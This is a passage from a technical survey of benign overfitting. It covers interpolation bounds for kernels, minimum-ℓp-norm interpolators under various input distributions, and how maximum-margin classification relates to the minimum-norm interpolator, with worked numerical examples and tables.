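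Barzilai and Shamir prove an upper bound for interpolation that does not need independence. For eigenvalues of order k^(−(1+a)), the bound requires the squared length of the tail, and of the rescaled head, to stay within a constant factor of its average for every input. Kernels on a sphere that depend only on the angle between the inputs meet this condition, because by symmetry every input has the same tail length. The signal error then goes to zero if the components of the true parameter fall fast enough, and the noise error is at most of order σ²n^(2a), up to logarithmic factors.

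For the Laplace and ReLU kernels, a is 1/d. The table compares the formula's prediction with the bound's growth factor, n^(2/d), at n = 1,000, leaving out the bound's constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions d | Eigenvalues fall like | Noise error from the formula | Growth factor in the proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | k^(−1.5) | 0.5σ² | 1,000 |
| 10 | k^(−1.1) | 0.1σ² | 4.0 |
| 100 | k^(−1.01) | 0.01σ² | 1.15 |

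The bound allows almost anything in two dimensions, but in a hundred it rules out rapid growth, which leaves much less room for the formula to be wrong about the kind of overfitting. Even in a hundred dimensions, the bound does not show that the noise error is as small as σ²/d.

### What holds without Gaussian features

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, prove that interpolation with the Laplace kernel does not overfit benignly when the input dimension d is fixed and odd. They regard the restriction to odd d as technical. They assume that the inputs fill the unit ball with a density bounded above and below, the true function is smooth and not identically zero, and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With probability at least 1 − O(1/√n), the excess risk is above a positive constant for every bandwidth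 at once, so choosing the bandwidth after seeing the data does not avoid the problem.

In odd dimensions, the squared norm for the Laplace kernel is a sum of the squared sizes of f and its derivatives up to order (d + 1)/2, where the i-th derivative has a weight of order w^(2i). The proof treats wide and narrow kernels separately:

- If w is at least of order n^(−1/d), the typical distance between neighbouring inputs, the norm keeps the derivatives of f̂ under control. At every training input, f̂ differs from the true function by exactly 1, and it cannot come back quickly. The error therefore remains in a ball of volume about 1/n around most training inputs, and n such balls add up to a constant.
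- If w is smaller, the derivatives hardly count and the norm is close to the average size of f̂ itself. The interpolator then drops towards zero between the training inputs. Its squared norm is at most two thirds of that of the true function, so it misses at least 18 per cent of the true function's length. Here the harm comes from losing the signal.

The two cases together cover every bandwidth. Mallinar and colleagues note that the constant shrinks exponentially as d grows, whereas their own formula gives the slower rate 1/d. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) extends the result to a broad class of kernels for any bandwidth, including one that adapts to the data.

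Overfitting can be harmful even without exact interpolation. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) consider kernels whose norm measures derivatives up to an order s between d/2 and 3d/4, with normally distributed noise. They prove that, with high probability, the excess risk is at least a constant times σ² for every function whose training error is below σ² by a fixed fraction and whose norm is at most a constant times that of the minimum-norm interpolator. Gradient descent with small steps meets the norm condition throughout training, so the theorem covers any run that stops too late, as well as ridge regression with too small a penalty. Haas and colleagues extend the result to the neural tangent kernels of ReLU networks of any fixed depth, for inputs on part of a sphere.

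A second theorem by Haas and colleagues removes the upper limit on s for kernels on the sphere that depend only on the angle between the two inputs. It shows only that the expected excess risk stays above a constant, and a few very bad data sets could be enough to cause this, as in the spline example.

Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, go beyond kernels by measuring roughness with the average q-th power of the derivatives, for any q ≥ 1. Kernel methods have q = 2, and for other values of q the interpolator is no longer a linear function of the labels. Their result covers derivatives up to an order k between d/q and 1.5d/q, and noise whose variance changes with the input. With high probability, any interpolator whose norm is at most γ times the smallest has an excess risk of at least a constant times γ^(−qd/(kq−d)).

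The bound weakens quickly as γ grows. With q = 2, d = 3 and k = 2, which matches the norm of the Laplace kernel, the exponent is −6, so doubling the permitted norm divides the bound by 64. An interpolator with a much larger norm than necessary may therefore still predict well, which is how the spiked kernels described below succeed.

### Networks trained on flipped labels

Mallinar and colleagues concluded from experiments on several tasks that interpolating networks are tempered. In one experiment, they trained Wide ResNets, which are residual networks with many channels per layer, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs after flipping a share of the training labels at random. Among networks that fitted every training label, test error rose with the share of flipped labels. As the number of training images grew, the plot of test error against that share approached a fixed curve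 above zero.

They compared fitting all the labels with early stopping on a different task, telling the digits 0 and 1 apart in photographs of house numbers. As n grew, the error of networks that fitted all the labels again became roughly proportional to the share of flipped labels. If training stopped at the best moment, the error approached zero, even with many wrong labels.

The same thing happened on a task where the best prediction was always 1. The inputs were points on a four-dimensional sphere and the labels were 1 plus normal noise of variance 1. A small ReLU network came close to the best prediction early in training. Once the training error fell below the noise variance, reducing it further meant fitting noise, and the test error rose until it levelled off.

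This pattern agrees with the power-law theory, but it does not show that the neural tangent kernel explains it. In classification, the test error rose by about one percentage point for each percentage point of labels flipped, whereas the kernel formula gives a smaller slope that depends on d. The observed slope remains unexplained.

### Letting the dimension grow with n

Kernel regression can overfit benignly if d grows along with n. Barzilai and Shamir prove this when n grows like d^τ, where τ is not a whole number, for inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions and kernels that depend only on the angle between two inputs. On the sphere, these include the Laplace, Gaussian and neural tangent kernels.

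The spectrum then splits into blocks, one for each polynomial degree ℓ. Each block contains about d^ℓ/ℓ! directions, all with the same eigenvalue. With d = 1,000 and τ = 1.5, n is about 31,600. The constant and linear functions make up 1,001 directions, far fewer than n, and the quadratic ones make up 500,499, far more than n. So k/n is about 0.03, and n/R_k is at most about 0.06. The running example has the same structure, with a small head followed by a long flat tail.

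Barzilai and Shamir's bound on the noise error is, up to constants,

σ²(d^(−(τ − m)) + d^(−(m + 1 − τ))),

where m is the whole part of τ. It is smallest halfway between two whole numbers. Near a whole number, n is comparable to the size of a block, and the bound no longer goes to zero. As n grows for a fixed d, the error therefore rises and falls repeatedly, a pattern known as multiple descent.

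However, the fit can learn only polynomials of degree up to m. With 31,600 examples in 1,000 dimensions, it learns the linear part of the signal and misses the rest. Learning quadratic functions would take far more than 500,000 examples. Overfitting is benign here only if the target is simple enough, and whether the limit describes a given data set depends on its actual n and d.

### Adding a narrow spike to the kernel

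In a fixed dimension, one can create the missing flat tail by hand. Haas and colleagues add a narrow spike to an ordinary smooth kernel K_s:

K(x, x′) = K_s(x, x′) + ρ exp(−‖x − x′‖/w).

If w is much smaller than the distance between any two training inputs, the spike adds ρ to the diagonal of the matrix of kernel values and almost nothing elsewhere. The coefficients a_i are then those of ridge regression on the smooth kernel with penalty ρ. At a new input, the spikes are practically zero, so the prediction is that of ridge regression. At a training input, the spike adds exactly the residual of the ridge fit. So ρ corresponds to the tail sum s in the linear model.

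Haas and colleagues prove that the excess risk goes to zero for a very wide class of input distributions if

- the smooth kernel can approximate any continuous function;
- ρ tends to zero, but so slowly that nρ⁴ still goes to infinity;
- w is at most n^(−(2+α)/d) divided by (9/4 + α/2) ln n, for some α > 0.

The power −2/d in the last condition comes from the distance between the closest pair of inputs, which is far smaller than the typical distance between neighboring inputs, n^(−1/d). For n = 1,000 and d = 2, the spikes must be narrower than about 0.00006 when the inputs fill a region of size 1. This is consistent with the negative results because the kernel changes with n and its interpolator has far larger derivatives than the smoothest one.

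With the right ρ, the spiked interpolator also learns at the best possible rate for functions of a given smoothness, up to a logarithmic factor. Tuned ridge regression on the smooth kernel alone reaches that rate too, so the spikes make interpolation harmless but don't improve the rate. *Benign Overfitting with Quantum Kernels* (2025) builds on the same construction for kernels from quantum computing.

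For neural networks, Haas and colleagues translate the spike into a small, fast ripple in the activation function. In one experiment they replaced max(0, t) with

max(0, t) + 0.014 sin(100t + π/4),

in a network with one hidden layer of 20,000 neurons, which they trained on 15 noisy points on a circle. The ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully. The modified one fitted every point and came close to the best possible test error. Because the activation is a sum, the trained network also splits into two parts, and the ReLU part alone gave a smooth curve without the spikes.

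The test used only fifteen points on a circle, and Haas and colleagues say it is unclear how to design such activations for more complex networks and data. Another possible approach is to change the starting weights, which *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) studies for networks with one hidden layer.

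## Other optimisers, other norms: the same data with a different smallest solution

A spectrum that makes overfitting benign for the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm can still make it harmful when an optimiser minimises a different norm. The data in the running example satisfy all the benign conditions for the Euclidean norm, but the interpolator that minimises the largest absolute parameter loses about 99 per cent of the signal. Adam and sign descent reach this interpolator in some regimes.

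Proofs for other norms are harder because their interpolators have no closed formula, and most of them need normally distributed inputs.

### Norms and dual exponents

Let d be the number of parameters, so that p is free to denote the exponent of a norm. For p ≥ 1 the ℓ_p norm is

‖θ‖_p = (|θ_1|^p + … + |θ_d|^p)^(1/p),

and ‖θ‖_∞ is the largest absolute entry. The Euclidean norm is ℓ_2. The dual exponent q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, so it is ∞ for p = 1, 2 for p = 2 and 1 for p = ∞. Hölder's inequality connects the two: |xᵀθ| ≤ ‖x‖_q ‖θ‖_p, with equality for a suitable θ. To fit a single label y at an input x, the parameters therefore need an ℓ_p norm of at least |y|/‖x‖_q. For the hand example with x = (2, 1) and y = 5 this gives 2.5 for ℓ_1, 2.24 for ℓ_2 and 1.67 for ℓ_∞, which are the norms of (2.5, 0), (2, 1) and (5/3, 5/3).

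Rotating the axes leaves a vector's Euclidean norm unchanged but can change its other ℓ_p norms. If we rotate (1, 0) by 45 degrees, its ℓ_1 norm rises from 1 to 1.41 and its ℓ_∞ norm falls to 0.71. So the spectrum alone no longer determines the result, which also depends on whether the strong directions line up with individual parameters. Most of the proofs assume they do, and from here on each strong or weak direction of the running example is one input coordinate.

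### A condition for every exponent above 1

Barzilai and Shamir split the coordinates into a head S, which carries the whole signal, and a noise-fitting block N, whose coordinates all have variance s_N². They assume independent sub-Gaussian coordinates and independent sub-Gaussian noise. For any fixed p > 1, including ∞, the excess risk of the minimum-ℓ_p-norm interpolator then goes to zero if |S| is much smaller than n and

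s_N² |N|^(2/q) |S|^(max(2/p − 1, 0)) ≪ n ≪ |N|^(min(2/q, 1)).

Here a ≪ b means that a/b tends to zero fast enough to absorb logarithmic factors. The left inequality preserves the signal, and the right one keeps the noise from harming prediction. For p = 2 they reduce to s_N²|N| ≪ n ≪ |N|, which agrees with the conditions of the ℓ_2 theorem.

Raising p above 2 makes the signal harder to keep, because the power of |N| on the left grows from 1 towards 2. Lowering p below 2 makes the signal easier to keep but requires far more weak coordinates, because the power on the right falls towards zero. At p = 1 that power would be zero, so the condition could never hold.

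In the running example, |N| is a million and s_N² is 10⁻⁴. The ℓ_2 norm requires s_N² to be far below n/|N| = 10⁻³, which holds by a factor of ten. The ℓ_∞ norm requires it to be far below n/|N|² = 10⁻⁹, but s_N² is 100,000 times larger than that.

### Why the head behaves like least squares

The proof rests on the dual problem from the section on inputs of varying size. With H and T again for the head and tail coordinates of the training inputs, and e = y − Hθ_head for the residual that the tail has to fit, it reads

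min{‖θ_tail‖_p : Tθ_tail = e} = max{eᵀα : ‖Tᵀα‖_q ≤ 1}.

The right side has only one unknown α_i per example. It cannot exceed the left side, by Hölder's inequality, since eᵀα = θ_tailᵀTᵀα. That the two sides are equal is a standard fact of convex optimisation.

Everything now depends on the shape of the set of allowed α. Each entry of Tᵀα is a weighted sum of one feature's values on the n examples, with weights α_i. If the inputs are normal, every entry is normal with standard deviation s_N‖α‖_2, whatever the direction of α. With very many entries their ℓ_q norm hardly varies, so

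‖Tᵀα‖_q ≈ κ‖α‖_2, with κ = s_N(|N| · E|G|^q)^(1/q)

and G a standard normal variable. The allowed set is nearly a ball of radius 1/κ, and the largest value of eᵀα on it is ‖e‖_2/κ. The head parameters therefore approximately minimise

‖θ_head‖_p^p + (‖y − Hθ_head‖_2/κ)^p.

For p = 2 this is ridge regression with penalty κ², which equals the tail sum of 100 in the running example. For other p, the residual still enters through its Euclidean length. If n is much larger than κ², the residual term dominates and the fit on the head coordinates is close to ordinary least squares. Since κ² is of order s_N²|N|^(2/q), this condition on n gives the left inequality. The factor with |S| appears only for p < 2, because a signal spread over many head coordinates then has an ℓ_p norm larger than its Euclidean norm.

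If the inputs aren't normal, the allowed set can differ in shape from a ball. Suppose the inputs are random signs ±s_N and p = ∞, so that q = 1. If α has equal weight on all examples, the entries of Tᵀα have an average size of about 0.8s_N‖α‖_2, by the central limit theorem. If α has all its weight on one example, every entry has size s_N‖α‖_2, which is 25 per cent more, so the allowed set has a dent along each axis.

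Barzilai and Shamir show that these dents do no harm for p > 1. With sub-Gaussian noise, no single example dominates the residual e, whose largest entry is at most about √(ln n/n) times its length. They take the best α, set every entry above about n^(−1/4) to zero, and prove that this makes almost no difference. What remains is spread over many examples, so the central limit theorem applies.

### The running example under five norms

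The table shows both sides of the condition for n = 1,000 and an estimate of the excess risk for normal inputs, with noise variance 1 and a single strong parameter equal to 1. Predicting zero would give an excess risk of 1. The estimate comes from solving the approximate head problem above and adding the tail's contribution.

| p | Left side (should be far below 1,000) | Right side (should be far above 1,000) | Excess risk |
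|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.64 |
| ∞ | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.99 |

The tail contributes only between 0.001 and 0.003 in every row, so the differences come from the head rather than from the fitted noise. The ℓ_∞ norm depends only on the largest parameter, so it is the same whether one weak feature or a million have parameters of a given size. Together, the weak features can fit all 1,000 labels without any parameter above 0.006. The strong parameter can rise to that size without increasing the norm, but there is little to gain from making it larger, so the fit recovers only about 0.6 per cent of its true value.

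With a weak enough tail, the ℓ_∞ norm barely penalises the signal. If s_N² were 10⁻¹², the tail would need parameters of about 40 to fit the noise, and head parameters below 40 would not increase the norm. The hidden penalty would vanish, and the head would be exactly ordinary least squares.

The row for p = 4/3 also shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition fails there because its right side equals n, yet the estimated risk is as low as for p = 1.5. Barzilai and Shamir state this limitation. Their theorem for general norms relaxes two of their assumptions, allowing unequal tail variances and some signal in the tail.

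### A bound for every small interpolator

For normal inputs, a different argument had already covered arbitrary norms. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, bound the worst test error among all interpolators whose norm is at most B, instead of analysing the smallest one directly. Up to a factor that tends to 1, and provided the tail has a large effective rank, they prove that every such interpolator has a total test error, noise included, of at most

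(B · E‖t‖_*)²/n,

where t is the tail of a random input and ‖·‖_* is the dual norm (ℓ_q for ℓ_p). The product B · E‖t‖_* is the Gaussian width of the set of allowed parameters, a measure of how well the best member of the set can line up with a random input. They also prove that some interpolator has a norm of at most about

‖θ*‖ + σ√n/E‖t‖_*.

The second term is the extra norm needed to fit the noise. Substituting this value for B gives (σ + ‖θ*‖E‖t‖_*/√n)², because the width cancels exactly in the noise term and leaves σ. The bound tends to σ² if the signal term vanishes. A bound with even a slightly larger leading constant would have a limit above σ², so it could not show benign overfitting.

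This is consistent with the earlier argument that norm-based bounds valid for every input distribution cannot prove benign overfitting, because Koehler and colleagues rely heavily on the distribution of the inputs. Their main tool, the Gaussian minimax theorem, replaces a problem involving a normal random matrix with a simpler one involving two normal random vectors. It has no exact counterpart for non-normal inputs.

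For the ℓ_2 norm in the running example, with σ = 1 and a signal of length 1, the squared norm of the interpolator is about 10.8 and the tail sum is 100. The leading term therefore gives a total error of 1.08, while the true error is about 1.02. An interpolator whose norm is 10 per cent larger gets a bound 21 per cent higher, which is useful if training stops near the smallest solution but not at it. The correction factor is much less favourable because its constant in the proof can be as large as 66. With that constant and ten strong directions, the theorem gives no bound for fewer than about 43,000 examples.

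### The ℓ_1 norm with normal inputs

Basis pursuit, the interpolator whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, was famous long before benign overfitting because it recovers sparse signals exactly from noiseless data. For years, the best upper bounds on its excess risk with noisy data were of order σ², and Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer conjectured that this risk could not go to zero.

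Koehler and colleagues found the first case with normal inputs in which the minimum-ℓ_1-norm solution overfits benignly. Their inputs combine a fixed head with d weak coordinates of equal variance, and their result requires ln d to be much larger than the number of examples, n. This is because the tail's effective rank for the ℓ_1 norm is only about 2 ln d, since the dual norm depends only on the largest coordinate in absolute value. For 1,000 examples, d would have to be far above 10⁴³⁴.

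Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum ℓ1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, removed this requirement for isotropic normal inputs and refuted the conjecture. If θ* has at most about n/ln(d/n)⁵ nonzero entries, and d lies between a multiple of n(ln n)² and exp(cn^(1/5)) for a constant c, the excess risk is

σ²/ln(d/n),

up to a relative error of order 1/√ln(d/n). It does not depend on θ* at all, since the ℓ_1 norm recovers the sparse signal almost perfectly.

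A rough calculation explains the logarithm. A minimum-ℓ_1 interpolator needs at most n nonzero parameters, so it fits the noise with about n of the d features, those that match it best. Among d random features, a share n/d has a correlation with the noise of more than t standard deviations, where t² is about 2 ln(d/n). To fit the noise with these features, the absolute values of the parameters must sum to about σ√n/t. These absolute values roughly follow an exponential distribution, whose mean square is twice its squared mean, so the sum of squares is about 2σ²/t² = σ²/ln(d/n).

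This is slow, since getting the excess risk down to 0.1σ² takes 22,000 times as many parameters as examples, and 0.01σ² takes e¹⁰⁰ times as many. The ℓ_2 norm has the opposite weakness on the same isotropic data. Fitting the noise adds almost no error, but the solution loses the signal. In the running example, where the ℓ_2 norm does well on both counts, the ℓ_1 norm would keep nearly all of the signal but have a noise error of roughly 0.15σ², about sixteen times that of the ℓ_2 norm.

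Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, recover the same rate without the Gaussian minimax theorem. They use the geometry of the polytope whose corners are the feature columns (the values of one feature on all n examples) and their negatives. The smallest ℓ_1 norm that fits a set of labels is the factor by which this polytope must be scaled to reach the label vector. For normal inputs, which their proof still requires, the polytope is nearly a ball when d/n is large.

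### The ℓ_1 norm with random signs

With other inputs the polytope can have another shape, and then the ℓ_1 norm can fail. Barzilai and Shamir take one head feature equal to ±1 and a tail of features equal to ±s_N, all independent random signs, with s_N < 1 and more than 2n · 2ⁿ features. Every possible pattern of n signs then almost certainly appears as a column of T, and the polytope is a cube. The smallest tail that fits a residual e has ℓ_1 norm

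max_i |e_i| / s_N,

whereas for normal inputs it would be proportional to the Euclidean length of e. So the head parameter minimises the largest residual, not the sum of squared residuals.

Suppose the true parameters are all zero, so the labels are pure noise ξ_i. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the head parameter is then the midpoint between the largest and smallest of the products x_iξ_i, where x_i is the head feature. A single outlier can move this midpoint arbitrarily far, whereas it would have little effect on an average over n examples. They choose noise of nearly constant size, except that each label's noise has a 1 in n chance of being 1 + √ln n times as large. Exactly one such outlier occurs with probability at least 1/e, and it moves the midpoint by at least σ√ln n/3. The excess risk is therefore at least σ² ln n/9 with probability at least 1/5, and this bound grows without limit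 as n increases. With normal inputs of the same variances and a large enough d, the excess risk would go to zero.

The theorem has limited practical relevance because it requires exponentially many features and specially built noise. It needs more than 20,480 features for ten examples and more than 10³⁰⁴ for a thousand, and even with a thousand examples the guaranteed risk is only 0.77σ². If the noise were always +σ or −σ, the midpoint would almost always be exactly zero, and with normal noise its squared error would be about 0.4σ²/ln n.

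Wang and colleagues also ran simulations with 400 examples, in which random signs and log-normal inputs gave the same excess risk as normal inputs, close to σ²/ln(d/n). A cube would need more than 10¹²⁰ features with 400 examples, so these simulations don't contradict the proof of failure. The theorem leaves open what happens to random signs when d is a moderate power of n.

Barzilai and Shamir ran a small experiment with features that are neither normal nor independent. They drew 75 random inputs z between 0 and π, gave each one 2,000 features cos(jz)/j, and set its label to cos(3z) plus noise of variance 0.1. The minimum-ℓ_1 interpolator was clearly worse than the ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞ ones. The choice of features may explain this. As with the kernel min(x, x′), the ℓ_2 norm measures the squared slope of the function, so the ℓ_2 solution comes close to joining the points with straight lines. The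 ℓ_1 solution uses at most 75 of the 2,000 cosines, each of which oscillates over the whole interval. None of the three is an example of benign overfitting, because the variances fall as 1/j², which is a tempered spectrum for the ℓ_2 norm.

### Heavier tails and falling spectra

Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues prove a similar result for 1 < p < ∞ in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, with weaker assumptions about extreme values. Bounded moments of order slightly above 4 are enough for every p > 2, as for the Euclidean norm. For p < 2 the required order is slightly above 2q, where 2q is 6 for p = 1.5 and 22 for p = 1.1.

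For an equal-variance tail and p < 2, Barzilai and Shamir bound the noise error by a multiple of σ²n/|N|^(2/q). Adamczak and colleagues improve this to order σ²n/|N|, apart from terms that vanish with the error in the head. In the running example at p = 1.5, this lowers the bound from 0.1σ² to 0.001σ², before constants. But their result still requires n to be at most a constant times |N|^(2/q), because otherwise the allowed set in the dual problem is not close enough to a ball.

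Their theorem allows unequal tail variances, so they can say which power laws it covers. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as k^(−α) up to some d that grows with n, and the signal lies in the strong directions. For 1 < p ≤ 2, their conditions can hold if α is below

2/q = 2(p − 1)/p,

which is 1/3 for p = 1.2, 2/3 for p = 1.5 and 1 for the Euclidean norm. A norm closer to ℓ_1 therefore needs a flatter spectrum, and it also needs more features. For α = 0.2, the permitted d lies between n and n^1.25 for p = 2, which is the range that Bartlett and colleagues found, and between about n^1.71 and n^2.14 for p = 1.5. Exactly at the critical rate, the conditions for p < 2 require a number of features that is exponential in a power of n. At faster rates they cannot hold. Since the conditions are only sufficient, this does not prove that overfitting is harmful there.

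### Sparse signals and isotropic inputs

Adamczak and colleagues' sufficient conditions miss some cases of benign overfitting. With isotropic inputs and a signal of fixed size, the conditions fail for every p. Yet Donhauser and colleagues had proved in 2022 that, for p between 1 and 2, the interpolator overfits benignly on isotropic normal inputs if only one parameter is nonzero. Their result covers the range of d in which n exceeds |N|^(2/q), which is exactly where the ball approximation breaks down. In that range, minimising the ℓ_p norm still favours sparse solutions and can identify the nonzero parameter, but this effect disappears at larger d.

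When d = n² and p approaches 1 slowly from above, the excess risk is of order σ²/n up to logarithms. The ℓ_1 norm favours sparse solutions more strongly, but its excess risk on the same data is of order σ²/ln n. The risk is lower with p slightly above 1 because the noise spreads over many more parameters. Kur and Bizeul (2026), a companion to the paper by Kur and Pathak, extends the upper bound to symmetric sub-Gaussian inputs, up to extra logarithms.

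Gradient descent can also combine two norms. Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Implicit Regularization Leads to Benign Overfitting for Sparse Linear Regression*, write the parameters as θ = v + λ(w² − u²), with the squares taken entry by entry. From a small start, the squared terms grow first and fit the sparse signal much as minimising the ℓ_1 norm would. The linear term v then fits the noise by spreading it thinly over all the features, as minimising the ℓ_2 norm would. This reproduces the two-step interpolators of Muthukumar and colleagues in a single run. For a signal with s nonzero entries and isotropic normal inputs, the excess risk is at most of order σ²s(ln d)⁵/n if, up to logarithms, n is at least of order s⁴ and at most of order √d.

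That is within logarithmic factors of the best rate any method can reach, but those factors are large. With a million parameters, (ln d)⁵ is about 500,000, so for 1,000 examples and any signal of moderate size, the bound is far larger than the error from predicting zero. The right λ also depends on the noise level, which one would have to estimate.

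## Classification with the logistic loss

In classification each label is +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of xᵀθ. Most classifiers are trained with the logistic loss instead of the squared loss. If the model has more parameters than examples, this loss generally has no minimum, so the parameters grow without limit during gradient descent. Their direction still converges to that of the separator with the largest distance to the nearest training input. On many high-dimensional data sets this separator equals the minimum-norm interpolator of the labels, and it can classify new inputs well even where the interpolator fails at regression.

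### Why only the direction converges

The logistic loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ln(1 + exp(−y_i x_iᵀθ)).

The score of example i is y_i x_iᵀθ, which is positive when the predicted sign is right. The data are separable if some θ gives every example a positive score. Linearly independent inputs are separable whatever their labels, because some θ interpolates the labels and so gives every example a score of 1. Doubling a separating θ doubles every score and lowers the loss, so repeated doubling brings the loss toward zero, though it never reaches zero.

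Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of Σ w_i y_i x_i to θ, with weights w_i = 1/(1 + exp(score of example i)). An example with a score of 10 has about 148 times the weight of one with a score of 15. Once the scores are large, the examples with the smallest scores therefore determine the later steps, and the direction of θ approaches that of a combination Σ α_i y_i x_i of those examples, where every α_i ≥ 0.

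That property identifies the maximum-margin separator, the solution of

minimise ‖θ‖ subject to y_i x_iᵀθ ≥ 1 for every i.

The distance from x_i to the boundary between the two predictions is its score divided by ‖θ‖, so the smallest norm gives the widest margin. The support vectors are the training points on the margin, whose score is exactly 1. Suppose θ̂ = Σ α_i y_i x_i meets the constraints, no α_i is negative, and α_i is positive only for support vectors. For any other θ that meets the constraints, θ̂ᵀθ = Σ α_i y_i x_iᵀθ ≥ Σ α_i = ‖θ̂‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the norm of θ is at least that of θ̂.

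Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, on separable data and with a small enough step size, θ_t/‖θ_t‖ converges to θ̂/‖θ̂‖. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) restate the theorem in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*.

The direction of the parameters converges extremely slowly. Suppose there are two examples with label +1 and inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1). The maximum-margin separator is (0.5, 1), so its second parameter is twice the first. With a step size of 1, the two scores after t steps are about ln(2t) and ln(t/2), so the parameters are about ½ ln(2t) and ln(t/2). The ratio of the second parameter to the first is 1.63 after 1,000 steps, 1.81 after a million and 1.90 after a trillion. Halving the gap between this ratio and 2 requires roughly squaring the number of steps. The loss is already near 10⁻⁶ after a million steps, so a training run would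 normally stop long before the direction settles.

### When every training point is a support vector

The minimum-norm interpolator of the ±1 labels, Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, gives every example a score of 1. It equals Σ α_i y_i x_i, where α_i is y_i times the i-th entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. If no α_i is negative, the argument above shows that it is also the maximum-margin separator, and gradient descent leads to the same classifier with the squared loss as with the logistic loss.

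This always happens if the inputs are nearly orthogonal. Suppose that every input has squared length ℓ and that no inner product of two different inputs exceeds c in size. Multiplying row i of the equation for the interpolator by y_i gives

α_i ℓ + Σ_{j≠i} α_j y_i y_j x_iᵀx_j = 1.

Let A be the largest |α_j|. The sum is then at most (n − 1)cA in absolute value, so A ≤ 1/(ℓ − (n − 1)c), and every α_i is positive if ℓ > 2(n − 1)c.

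For independent normal inputs with variance 1 in every direction, ℓ is about p and c is about 2√(p ln n), so this argument needs p to exceed roughly 16n² ln n, or 110 million for n = 1,000. This requirement is far too strict because the argument treats all the inner products as if they had the same effect on α_i, when their signs vary and they mostly cancel.

A formula that leaves out one example at a time gives a better estimate:

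α_i = (1 − y_i x_iᵀθ̂₋ᵢ)/h_i².

Here θ̂₋ᵢ is the minimum-norm interpolator of the other n − 1 examples, and h_i is the distance from x_i to their span. So α_i is negative only if θ̂₋ᵢ gives example i a score above 1. With equal variances and random labels, these scores have a standard deviation of about √(n/p), and the largest of the n scores is about √(2 ln n) times that. This maximum stays below 1 if p is above roughly 2n ln n, which is about 14,000 for n = 1,000.

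Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, prove that when variances are equal, p > 10n ln n + n − 1 is enough for all points to be support vectors with probability at least 1 − 2/n. For n = 1,000, this threshold is about 70,000. They also give a condition for unequal variances, but in their simulations all points became support vectors well before that condition held.

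In the running example, not all training points are support vectors. If the label is the sign of the first strong coordinate, u, a fit to the other points gives a left-out point a score of about 0.73|u|, which exceeds 1 for about 17 per cent of the inputs. The maximum-margin solution therefore differs from the minimum-norm interpolator, and results about the interpolator do not automatically apply to the logistic loss.

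### A shrunken signal can still decide the sign

For normal inputs, the prediction on a new input is a·u + c·v, where v is a standard normal variable independent of u. Muthukumar and colleagues call a the survival of the signal and c the contamination from all other features. If the target is the number u itself, the regression error is (1 − a)² + c². If the target is only the sign of u, the prediction is wrong when v/u < −a/c. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution, so this happens with probability

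½ − (1/π) arctan(a/c).

Regression requires a close to 1 and c close to 0, but classification only requires c to be small compared with a, because multiplying θ by a positive constant doesn't change the predicted labels.

With ten eigenvalues of 1 and a million of 0.01, regression fails because the fit keeps only 9 per cent of the signal. Training on signs instead of numbers multiplies the signal by a further √(2/π) = 0.80, so a is 0.073. The contamination c is about 0.031, almost all of it from the tail. The signal is 2.3 times the contamination, so the classifier gets the sign wrong for 13 per cent of new inputs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

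The table varies the tail eigenvalue, with n = 1,000. The classification columns describe the minimum-norm interpolator of the signs, and the regression column describes the interpolator of noise-free values of u.

| Tail eigenvalue | Share of signal kept | Regression error | a | c | Wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91% | 0.0085 | 0.73 | 0.056 | 2.4% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.041 | 3.3% |
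| 0.01 | 9% | 0.83 | 0.073 | 0.031 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 42% |

In the last two rows, every training point is a support vector, so these figures also hold for the maximum-margin separator. The sufficient condition for unequal variances fails in the third row by a factor of more than 1,000, which shows how conservative it is.

Flipping a share ν of the training labels multiplies a by 1 − 2ν and barely changes c. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, the classifier in the third row reproduces every wrong label but still gets the true sign wrong for only 16 per cent of new inputs.

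Muthukumar and colleagues prove how far the two tasks can separate as n grows. A special case of their theorem has one strong direction of variance λ_1, which carries the signal, and about n² weak directions of variance 1. The tail sum is n², so the fit keeps a share λ_1/(λ_1 + n) of the signal, while the contamination is about 1/√n. Let λ_1 be a power of n:

- If λ_1 grows faster than n, both errors go to zero.
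- If λ_1 grows faster than √n but more slowly than n, the classification error goes to zero, but the regression error tends to that of predicting zero.
- If λ_1 grows more slowly than √n, the classifier ends up no better than guessing.

Their proof assumes normal inputs and a signal that lies entirely in the strong directions. They expect the result to extend to independent sub-Gaussian features but not to kernels.

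A wide margin does not explain these successes. With equal variances, the interpolator's margin is about √(p/n), which grows with p while the classification error rises towards one half. For this reason, classical margin-based bounds were uninformative in the experiments of Muthukumar and colleagues.

### Two clusters with flipped labels

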